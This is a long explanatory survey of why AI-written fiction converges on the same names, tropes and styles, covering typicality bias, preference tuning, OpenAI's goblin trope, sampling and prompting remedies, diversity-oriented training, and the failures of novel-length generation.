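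Training a model to imitate examples doesn't have to make its output less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on human survey answers and human solutions to programming problems. Some models began with too little variety and some with too much, but with enough human examples, all of them moved towards the human level. Neither task is much like fiction, but the result suggests that models converge more because of what developers train them to imitate than because of imitation itself.

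### A taste for familiar text

Preference tuning could reduce variety even if every judge were careful and every calculation exact. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. (The title refers to their proposed remedy, a way of prompting for several answers at once.)

The argument starts with the score that a judge gives a text:

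score = true quality + α × log(p)

Here p is the probability that the starting model would write that text, which stands in for how familiar it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Training tries to raise the average score but also applies a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model. The mathematics of this trade-off is well known. The ideal result gives each text a new probability proportional to p × exp(score/β). Substituting the score gives

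new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

When several texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for all and cancels out. Each text's probability is then proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than 1 whenever judges have any bias towards the familiar.

Suppose a model could write three stories that judges consider equally good, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Training therefore raises the chance that two people who each ask for a story get the same one from 38 percent to 64 percent.

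Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence of some bias, but those estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* used probabilities per token in the test and probabilities of complete texts in the derivation. More probable answers may also be clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding quality.

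### Why temperature is different

Temperature also raises probabilities to a power, and a temperature of one third corresponds to a power of 3. But temperature applies the power to one token at a time, whereas the derivation applies it to whole texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* proves that the two are not equivalent, and a small example shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a model begins a story with "Elias" 40 percent of the time and with "The" 60 percent. After "Elias" it always tells the same lighthouse story, and after "The" it tells one of six other stories, each with an overall probability of 0.1. Cubing the probability of each whole story gives 0.064 for the lighthouse story and 0.001 for each of the others, so the lighthouse story's share rises from 40 to 91 percent. Lowering the temperature to one third instead cubes the probability of each first word, which gives 0.064 for "Elias"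 and 0.216 for "The", so the lighthouse story's share falls to 23 percent.

Temperature adjusts the probabilities of next words without regard to the stories they lead to, as *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power above one favours openings that lead to a few very probable stories, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) points out. So if preference tuning has narrowed a model by favouring such openings, a user can't simply reverse it by raising the temperature.

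Sometimes the model's preference is also too strong for a higher temperature to correct. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even spread of choices, models gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time. In some cases the odds in favour of that option were over a million to one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which would still leave them above a thousand to one.

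### Is familiarity enough to explain it?

Typicality bias makes the starting model's most likely outputs even more likely, at the expense of the others. In the example with three stories, the probability of the least likely one fell from 0.2 to 0.05. "Elara" appears about once per million words in the web fiction that Olmo 3 learned from, so a bias towards the familiar should have made the name even rarer. The theory can explain Elara only if the name was already likely to appear in answers to "Write a story" before preference tuning began. The example answers might have made it likely, but nobody has shown that they did.

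A model can also lose its variety without any such bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examine the same trade-off between score and penalty in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two texts start out equally probable, the ideal result makes the higher-scoring one exp(difference in score/β) times as likely as the other. With a β of 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Any small, consistent preference, such as for sad endings or lighthouses, would therefore be enough to reduce variety. If the scores are equal, the texts keep their starting proportions, so rare ones remain rare.

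This makes typicality bias less necessary to explain why a model's output narrows. The bias still helps explain why different companies' models narrow in similar directions, since their judges may all prefer familiar text.

Many of these judges are now AI models, so training might create a loop by making models both write more predictably and favor predictable writing when they judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with successive versions of two small models. Post-training did make the stories more predictable. Surprise per token, measured with an unrelated model, fell by 7 to 9 percent for one model and about 24 percent for the other. Nearly all of that drop came with training on example answers. But the models' preference for predictable stories hardly changed when they acted as judges. The study used only ten prompts, so a change of up to about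 5 percentage points on the most unequal pairs remains possible.

When asked which of two texts was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, although both base models did. One trained judge chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. The trained judges passed the same test when asked which text was better.

### OpenAI's goblins

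OpenAI, which could inspect its own training, has given the clearest account of how a particular trope arose. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

The company first looked into it in November 2025, after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in their check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody was very worried at the time.

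The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI intended the score to reward playful language, but it also rewarded mentions of goblins.

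This didn't explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. The company tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It thinks the habit spread from one setting to the other, and that reusing the model's own outputs as example answers then reinforced it. The example answers for GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

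OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the start of the instruction, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Wired had reported on the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

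The company's explanation is convincing, although it doesn't report training the same model again without the faulty score, which would be the most direct test. Independent experiments show that a habit like this can spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to say "Goblin" under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When the training prompt described a character very different from the model's usual one, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

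Zhao and colleagues also found that if a model had first learned a habit without a special prompt, later training under another prompt spread it much more widely. This may be relevant to OpenAI's Nerdy personality, since goblins had already appeared in the company's general example answers.

The goblins are also hard to explain by familiarity alone. Goblins are unusual in explanations of computer code, and they became common because responses that mentioned them scored higher. Something similar could have happened with Elias and the lighthouse keepers, but no developer has published an equivalent investigation of them.

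### Other models' output, filters and annotators

Copying between models is probably an important part of the explanation, since a model trained on another model's writing picks up its habits. Roughly three quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data derive from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the two-model branch that Karouzos and colleagues studied learned almost entirely from other models' answers. This would explain why "Elara" is almost absent from published books but appears 108 times per million words in Olmo's post-training stories.

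Copying can't explain where the habit began, because some model had to write about Elara first. The evidence is also much better for Olmo than for the largest companies' models, whose training data isn't public. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on the same kind of preference data, but they can't check this.

They suggest that content filtering explains why so few stories have so much influence. A model that has learned to avoid sex, crude jokes and other people's characters may have little left except kindly craftsmen in quiet villages. This is reasonable, but filtering is unlikely to be enough by itself. Even if all 3,053 stories survived, filtering would have to remove about 96 percent of all the post-training stories before the 11 words appeared in 88 percent of the rest. Filtering might make the lighthouse stories more common at first, and preference tuning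 might then increase their share further. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the fan fiction and adult stories and one without them.

The people who compare answers may also pass on their own taste in words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue thousands of scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's. They also recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length, one of which had more of the words that the post-trained version overused. After excluding careless participants, Juzek and Ward found that people chose that abstract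 52.4 percent of the time.

Nobody would notice such a slight preference in a single annotator, but training can amplify it over thousands of comparisons. The preference also seems to differ from typicality bias, since the base model hardly ever used some of these words. But the experiment doesn't show that the annotators' background matters, because it had no participants from other regions, who might have made the same choices. It also tested scientific prose rather than fiction.

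### Would a larger model be less repetitive?

Sameness doesn't appear to fade as models grow, which suggests that limited ability isn't its main cause. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to save money, but they report that large and small models from the same family tell similar stories. Mahapatra compared how often 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and "delve into", appeared in text from 13 models and in human text. Larger models were no closer to human writing. The correlation between model size and average deviation from human text was 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

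But the study included so few models that it could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Most of the features also appear in essays and reports, so they reveal little about plots or characters.

In his other experiment, Mahapatra trained four small models of the same size from scratch, three of them with a bonus for spreading probability over more words. With the largest bonus, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct rose from 28 to 80 percent. This shows that changing the training objective can greatly change repetition, even when model size stays the same. But the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also about 16 times higher, so much of the added variety was probably nonsense.

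He also argues that post-training isn't responsible for the AI style, because the base and post-trained versions of four models didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence, since four pairs are too few to establish much and the average deviation more than doubled in three of them. Base models do have stylistic habits of their own. The one in *Narrative Flattening* already moved between subjects more evenly than the human authors did. For fiction, the comparisons between successive versions of the same model are more informative, and they show large losses of variety with no change in model size.

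## Can the sameness be removed?

A particular name or phrase is fairly easy to remove from AI fiction, but the kinds of stories that models tell are much harder to change. Remedies range from adding a line to a prompt, which anyone can do, to retraining, which requires access to the model itself.

### Telling a model what to avoid

The simplest remedy is a list of banned phrases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, says that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt to reduce them. The prompt bans words and phrases such as "delve", "foster", "leverage", "it's worth noting" and "genuinely", as well as some sentence patterns, such as a question that the writer immediately answers, and "This isn't about X. It's about Y."

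OpenAI gives no figures for how well this works. Most of the list concerns reports and technical writing, and it contains no character names or plot elements. Listing phrases may also backfire. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) warn in *Antislop* of a "pink elephant problem", in which mentioning a forbidden word makes a model more likely to use it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested such instructions on character names. Twenty models wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, most of them based on five pictograms that had to appear in a fixed order. The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If 4 of 10 characters are called Elara and the other 6 all have different names, the chance is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 13 percent. This measure doesn't rely on a list of names already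 known to be overused, so it also detects new ones.

The table shows averages across the models for some of the methods tested.

| Method | Share of characters with the most common name | Different names per model | Real first names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 20.9% | 75 | 52% |
| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 78 | 46% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 7.9% | 154 | 20% |
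| Reviewer program that requests new names | 5.0% | 129 | 38% |
| Several sets of names, with a running count | 2.6% | 206 | 44% |

The vague instruction achieved nothing. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though this could easily be chance.

Banning specific names led the models to use about twice as many different names, but they also developed new favourites. Google's Gemma 3 switched from Tiber to Hemlock, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models switched from Elara to Zog. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. On average, the chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3 percent to about 1.6 percent, which contradicts the researchers' statement that the new names "concentrate just as heavily" as the old ones.

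The ban's bigger drawback was that it made the names less believable. The share of characters with real first names fell from 52 to 20 percent in English stories and from 43 to 9 percent in German ones. Llama 3.3, which had used proper names in only 12 percent of its stories, named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine under the ban. The list of forbidden names may have led the model to put more weight on names.

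The most effective method, which the researchers call speculative naming, has the model write a story with placeholders for the names. The model then proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability. A program counts the names used so far and rejects any set containing a name already given to 2 percent or more of the characters. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4 percent, which is probably lower than in human fiction, since novelists often reuse common names. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

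There is little evidence that the new names made the stories better. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In comparisons with ordinary stories, they found the names from speculative naming more natural in 6 of the 8 that had a clear winner, but they found the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Chance could easily produce either result.

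### Changing how tokens are drawn

Instructions leave the model's way of choosing tokens alone. Someone who controls the software that runs the model can change that too.

The most common sampling methods discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the earlier example with "door" (0.5), "letter" (0.3) and "window" (0.2), min-p with a fraction of one half sets the cutoff at 0.25 and discards "window".

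These methods narrow the choice when used alone. They are useful because they allow a higher temperature with less risk of nonsense, but raising the temperature did little to vary plots in Thennal D K and Hatzel's experiments.

Two other methods target repetition directly. DRY ("don't repeat yourself") blocks sequences that have already appeared several times in the same text, which prevents loops. XTC ("exclude top choices") removes the most likely tokens so that the model has to use a less obvious one. Paech and colleagues point out that DRY can't detect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories, and that the tokens XTC removes aren't necessarily part of a cliché.

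Their own method, the Antislop sampler, works on whole phrases. Banning single tokens is crude because a model may split "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", so a ban on its first token would also remove "cat". The Antislop sampler waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The formula is

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s),

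where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list with a strength of 0.2. Where the word would appear, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next most likely word, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about a twentieth as much. With min-p at one tenth, "mural" doesn't qualify, so the essay can still mention tapestry. At a strength of 0.4, the probability of "tapestry" falls to about 0.0001, and "mural" usually replaces it.

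Paech and colleagues built the lists by comparing 2,000 stories from each model with human writing. A small Gemma model used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The sampler could block up to 8,000 words and phrases completely with no loss in writing quality. Banning the first token of each of the 8,000 instead reduced the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100. But GPT-5 assigned the scores, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with human readers in future work.

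This backtracking slows the software down, and longer lists of banned phrases slow it more. It produced text 69 percent more slowly with 1,000 banned phrases and 96 percent more slowly with 8,000.

People who use the leading commercial models often can't change the sampling. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does.

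Better sampling may also leave the underlying cause in place. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that adjusting token probabilities can't reliably fix mode collapse, because the model's internal state is already confined to a small region when it produces those probabilities.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their theory of typicality bias, needs no access to the model's settings. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each. A prompt might read:

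> Suggest five openings for a short story about a bear. Next to each, put the probability that you would have written it. Leave out any opening with a probability of 0.10 or more.

The idea is that the most typical response depends on the request. It is a stereotyped story when a user asks for one story, but a varied set when the user asks for a range of stories, each with a probability. If this is right, preference tuning hides much of a model's variety without destroying it.

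One of their examples is a prompt for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompting, at the start of all three stories shown, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the first story is about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia. In the second, the last star in the universe goes out, and in the third, a DJ collapses behind his turntables.

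Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, on an automatic measure of difference in meaning. When a 70-billion-parameter model was tested on poems, the base version scored 45 percent on this measure. After preference tuning, the model scored 11 percent with an ordinary prompt and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling.

People noticed a smaller improvement. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average results:

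| | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once, and asking for probabilities added very little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports something similar for simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 93 percent of the possibilities with a plain request and 87 percent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities. Probabilities seem to help more with stories and poems, where asking for five alone made little difference.

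An AI judge gave lower quality scores to texts from the basic version of verbalized sampling, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. More elaborate versions, which have the model reason first or produce several batches in one conversation, improved the quality of the larger models' writing.

A model that answers each request separately still has no access to what it wrote for other people. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also tested speculative naming without the running count, using only placeholders and verbalized sampling. This removed 89 percent of the repetition in names, compared with about 60 percent for placeholders alone. But Elara remained one small Qwen model's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12 percent of characters. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity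 in Large Language Models* likewise argues that methods designed to vary a small set of answers start to produce repeats when a user keeps asking for more.

### Training for variety

Retraining can change a model's output for every user, without special prompts. The narrowest version targets particular phrases. Paech and colleagues used their sampler to find where a model was about to write a banned phrase, then trained the model to prefer other tokens there. For example, when a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the training makes "Elara" less likely and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely.

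This removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned phrases from a small Gemma model's writing, barely changed its quality score, and made slow backtracking afterwards unnecessary. On a larger Llama model, which was easier to damage, the researchers trained only the final layer and removed 66 percent. Ordinary preference tuning on the same examples lowered the Gemma model's quality score from 68 to between 55 and 63.

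But removing clichés didn't make the Gemma model's vocabulary more varied. Its word-variety score was 95 to 101 percent of the original, depending on the length of the list. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested a larger Gemma model trained by this method and found that the chance of a shared name had fallen from 9.1 to 4.4 percent. Elara had dropped out of the top three names, but Tiber was still the most common.

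A more general approach is to change which answers preference tuning rewards. Developers often train a model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to a prompt over its lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead select a group of good answers and a group of poor ones, then train the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common poor one.

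Suppose a model writes four stories. Two are about lighthouses and score 9 and 3, one is about a tax inspector and scores 8.5, and one is about a talking spoon and scores 2. Ordinary preference tuning would train the model to prefer the better lighthouse story to the talking spoon story, which teaches it to write more about lighthouses. The new method would treat 9 and 8.5 as good enough and 3 and 2 as poor. It would then train the model to prefer the tax inspector story to the worse lighthouse story, which teaches it to write less about lighthouses. The tax inspector story scores half a point below the best one, so the method trades a little quality for variety.

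Lanchantin and colleagues had models describe 10,000 imaginary people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid descriptions. A small Llama model averaged 24 percent. Ordinary preference tuning on answers the model wrote during training lowered this to 9 percent, while the new method raised it to 54 percent and left an automatic quality score about the same. GPT-4o used only 38 occupations in 10,000 descriptions. In a separate test on stories, the new method increased diversity by 74.6 percent, and its stories won about as many quality comparisons as those from standard methods.

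*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual pairs but weights them differently. A pair counts for more in training when its preferred story differs a lot from the other stories written to the same prompt. A pair whose preferred story has an average distance of 0.6 from the others counts three times as much as one whose preferred story has an average distance of 0.2.

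Researchers trained language models on human stories from a Reddit writing forum and used readers' upvotes as a measure of quality. According to The Decoder, the method made the texts 23 percent more diverse and lowered their quality scores by 5 percent. The best model, with only 8 billion parameters, was about as diverse as the human stories and scored close to GPT-4o on quality. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model's stories included one about bear princes and one set underwater.

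This is probably the most encouraging result for fiction, because the variety came from human writers. But the quality scores reflect what Reddit users like in very short stories. The method also needs several good stories for each prompt. Quality fell when prompts had too few, although the researchers could correct this by adjusting the method or choosing better examples.

Newer methods build on the same idea. *Creative Preference Optimization*, by Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, adds rewards for novelty and surprise, while *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* rewards a group of answers for differing in meaning. *PRISM* (2026) aims to let users choose when they want diverse output, which matters because a model that varies its plots shouldn't also vary its answers to factual questions.

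*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, with the base model. The researchers train it further on creative writing. To make the result follow instructions, they subtract the original base model's internal settings from the assistant's and add a fraction of the difference to the newly trained model. Adding the whole difference could also bring back the assistant's habits, so the fraction is a compromise. They then train the model with reinforcement learning.

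At least one company, a new lab that considers the sameness of AI prose a training problem, has tried to sell a solution. A review of its writing model in the online publication Every, *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (August 2026), concluded that the lab had made the writing "less predictable—but not necessarily any better". This is one reviewer's opinion, but it is a reasonable warning about the studies above, most of which measured diversity far more carefully than quality. The reviewer also wondered whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had neglected writing because coding is more lucrative. If so, they may have left some fairly easy improvements untried.

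### New words for the same story

Most of these methods remove patterns that someone has already noticed, or raise a general diversity score. Neither necessarily changes how a model constructs a story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two deeper patterns, a story's emotional course and how it opens. Both became less varied during post-training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity.

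This fits the StoryScope result that removing clichés and purple prose from Gemini's stories barely made them harder to identify. It also fits the study of names, where the stories became more alike without the pictograms, whichever naming method the researchers used. Average similarity rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

The pictograms helped because they gave each story different starting material. The invented authors' biographies in Wilkens's experiment did the same on a larger scale. A writer who supplies an unusual premise, a setting they know well and a character with a particular problem can probably get a less typical story from the same model, though much of the originality then comes from the writer.

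Software could supply the premises instead, and keep a running count of plots as speculative naming does for names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* suggests that its method could extend to other kinds of repetition, but doesn't test this. Plots would be much harder to change than names, because a program can replace Elara with Nadia after the story is finished, while a new ending may require changes to everything that leads up to it.

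## Why is a whole novel harder than a short passage?

A model writes a novel the same way it writes a paragraph, one token at a time. But a novel has many more places for small faults, and a passage can contradict something from 200 pages earlier. A whole book also takes hours to read, so researchers have tested far fewer books than short passages.

### Loops

The oldest obstacle to generating long text is that models get stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that this happened largely because programs of the time often searched for the most probable text, which turned out bland, incoherent or repetitive. The paper proposed top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the likelier ones. This produced much better prose and is still common.

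The most probable text can be repetitive because a story can move on in many ways, each of which is unlikely on its own. Suppose the chance of restating the last sentence is 30 percent, and the other 70 percent is split equally among 20 ways of moving on. Each of those has a chance of only 3.5 percent, so a program that always takes the likeliest option will restate the sentence, even though moving on was more likely overall. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in models solving math problems. It should apply to fiction too, since a story usually has many acceptable next sentences.

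Loops also strengthen as they continue. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a sentence becomes more likely the more it is repeated. If the program always picks the most likely token, the loop may never end. Picking tokens at random can end it, but the chance of that shrinks as the loop goes on. When the chance of another repeat is 90 percent, the loop lasts about nine more repeats on average. At 99.9 percent, it lasts about a thousand.

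Training data also affects how much a model repeats itself. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) sorted text by how repetitive it was, split it into six parts, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. In one collection of Wikipedia articles, 3.6 percent of the two-word sequences in the human text were repeats, compared with 47 percent in the output of a model trained on it. Randomly hiding repeated words from the model during training reduced this to 10 percent, but made the model worse at predicting real text.

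Assistants now rarely loop under normal settings, so this research is mainly of historical interest. One reason may be that they are trained on instructions and answers that contain little repetition. When the researchers in the same study trained Llama 2 on a common set of such data, its share of repeats fell from 48 to 15 percent. Larger models also looped less, although the gains shrank as the models grew.

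In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked nine recent models that anyone can download for texts of at least 2,000 words at a temperature of 1. Between 90 and 93 percent of the texts were healthy, meaning they didn't end in a loop and an AI judge gave every passage it read at least 6 out of 10 for coherence.

They also prevented ten models from ending their stories before 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words. Average quality fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to about 2.5 at the end. The test was deliberately harsh, because a model that has finished its story and can't stop can do little but pad or repeat. The smallest of the ten also had only a billion parameters.

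Small reasoning models still often loop at low temperatures. In Pipis and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, one small model looped in 30 percent of its answers at temperature 0, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4 percent.

Raising the temperature breaks loops but can ruin a long text. At one step in a science-fiction story, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p allowed from 4 to 51,845, about 40 percent of the model's vocabulary. Roush and colleagues think long texts fail because small errors accumulate, with each odd word making the text less like anything in the model's training data. The sampling method that worked best at high temperatures keeps only tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest one. This typically leaves just one token per step, which keeps long text stable but adds little variety.

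### Small faults over 100,000 words

Even a model that never loops can repeat itself too much over a book. Suppose a model uses a stock phrase once every 1,000 words (an invented figure). A 2,000-word story would contain it about twice, which few readers would mind, but a 100,000-word novel would contain it about 100 times.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novel has 100 scenes and each has a 2 percent chance of seriously contradicting the rest of the book. If the scenes are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one serious contradiction is about 87 percent. To get that chance below 10 percent, the model would have to seriously contradict the book in no more than about one scene in a thousand.

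The scenes in a real novel depend on one another, and later scenes have more earlier ones to contradict. Ten scenes form 45 pairs, while 100 scenes form 4,950. If every pair were equally likely to clash, a book ten times as long would have about 100 times as many contradictions.

The evidence so far suggests slower growth. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI checker searched each story for contradictions and had to quote the conflicting passages. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The table shows some of the results.

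| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

If these rates held over 100,000 words, the checker would find about one contradiction in a novel by GPT-5 and five in one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true numbers might be nearly twice as high, because the checker found only 55 percent of the errors the researchers planted in a separate test. That is still not many, and newer models may do better. But nobody knows whether the rates hold at ten times the length, and the study has no figures for human authors, who also make mistakes.

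*ConWriter* (2026) also found that some models made fewer contradictions per word in stories four times as long. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean long stories are easier, since a small number of errors spread over more words can produce a lower rate.

Most of the errors reported in *Lost in Stories* concern facts, details or the order of events. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. Mistakes about geography came, on average, 31 percent of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, which would be 31,000 words in a 100,000-word novel. Slips in point of view came much sooner, after about 5 percent.

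Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, so the earlier fact is usually still available to them, but they may fail to use it. Roush and colleagues hid 16 small pieces of information in the text of novels and asked models to retrieve them. With a million tokens of text, roughly seven average novels, the models recovered only 73 to 78 percent of the pieces even with the best sampling methods. Writing a scene is harder than answering such a question, because a model asked to "write chapter 12" gets no reminder that the heroine lost her keys in chapter 3.

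The model's own probabilities may give some warning of errors. In two Qwen models, passages containing errors had 12 and 19 percent more uncertainty per token than the stories as a whole. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that software could check a story whenever uncertainty rises. But names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are correct, so a fairer test would compare wrong details with correct ones.

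### Drifting style, repeated openings and early endings

In a long text, a model can also stop following the style the writer asked for. In *Is Claude Opus 5 an improvement for writers?*, a review for the writing-tool company Novelcrafter, Kate found that the model followed her style guide for a few hundred words and then drifted back to its own habits, including constant metaphors and explaining emotions that the scene had already made clear. It also copied her sentences. Her line "Copper doesn't care if you're cold" reappeared almost immediately in the continuation.

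This is one practitioner's impression, without a blind comparison or a count of how often it happened. The ConStory-Bench checker recorded fewer than 0.25 inconsistencies of style or tone per 10,000 words for every model. But it looks for pairs of conflicting passages, so it could easily miss a gradual drift. Kate's remedy was to ask for shorter pieces, which takes more tokens and more work from the writer.

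Writing a story in pieces can make its chapters too alike. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* gave four models the first sentences of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works, most of them novels and novellas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The researchers sorted every sentence in the resulting four-chapter stories by how it presents the setting. One category covers sentences that convey a place through mood and the senses, such as a smell of dust or a threatening sky. In the first 15 sentences, about 19 percent of the human-written sentences fell into this category, compared with 47 percent of GPT-4.1's in English and 38 percent in German.

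Frank Norris's *McTeague* opens with a man eating his Sunday dinner. In the next sentences, he buys a pitcher of beer, returns to his office, lights his pipe and falls asleep. In GPT-4.1's version, he stays at the table, turning a fork in his hands under a "sullen, unpolished grey" sky.

Atmosphere increased again at the start of every chapter, as if each began a new book. In English, it also increased towards the end of the chapter for three of the four models. These increases are partly an effect of the method, since the researchers prompted for each chapter separately. But the changes within chapters were at most 9 percentage points, while the English stories exceeded the human level by 11 to 21 points overall, and the excess was already present in the first chapter, before any request to continue. In German, only GPT-4.1 stayed above the human level throughout, so the excess isn't universal.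 The comparison with old novels may also exaggerate it if modern fiction is more atmospheric.

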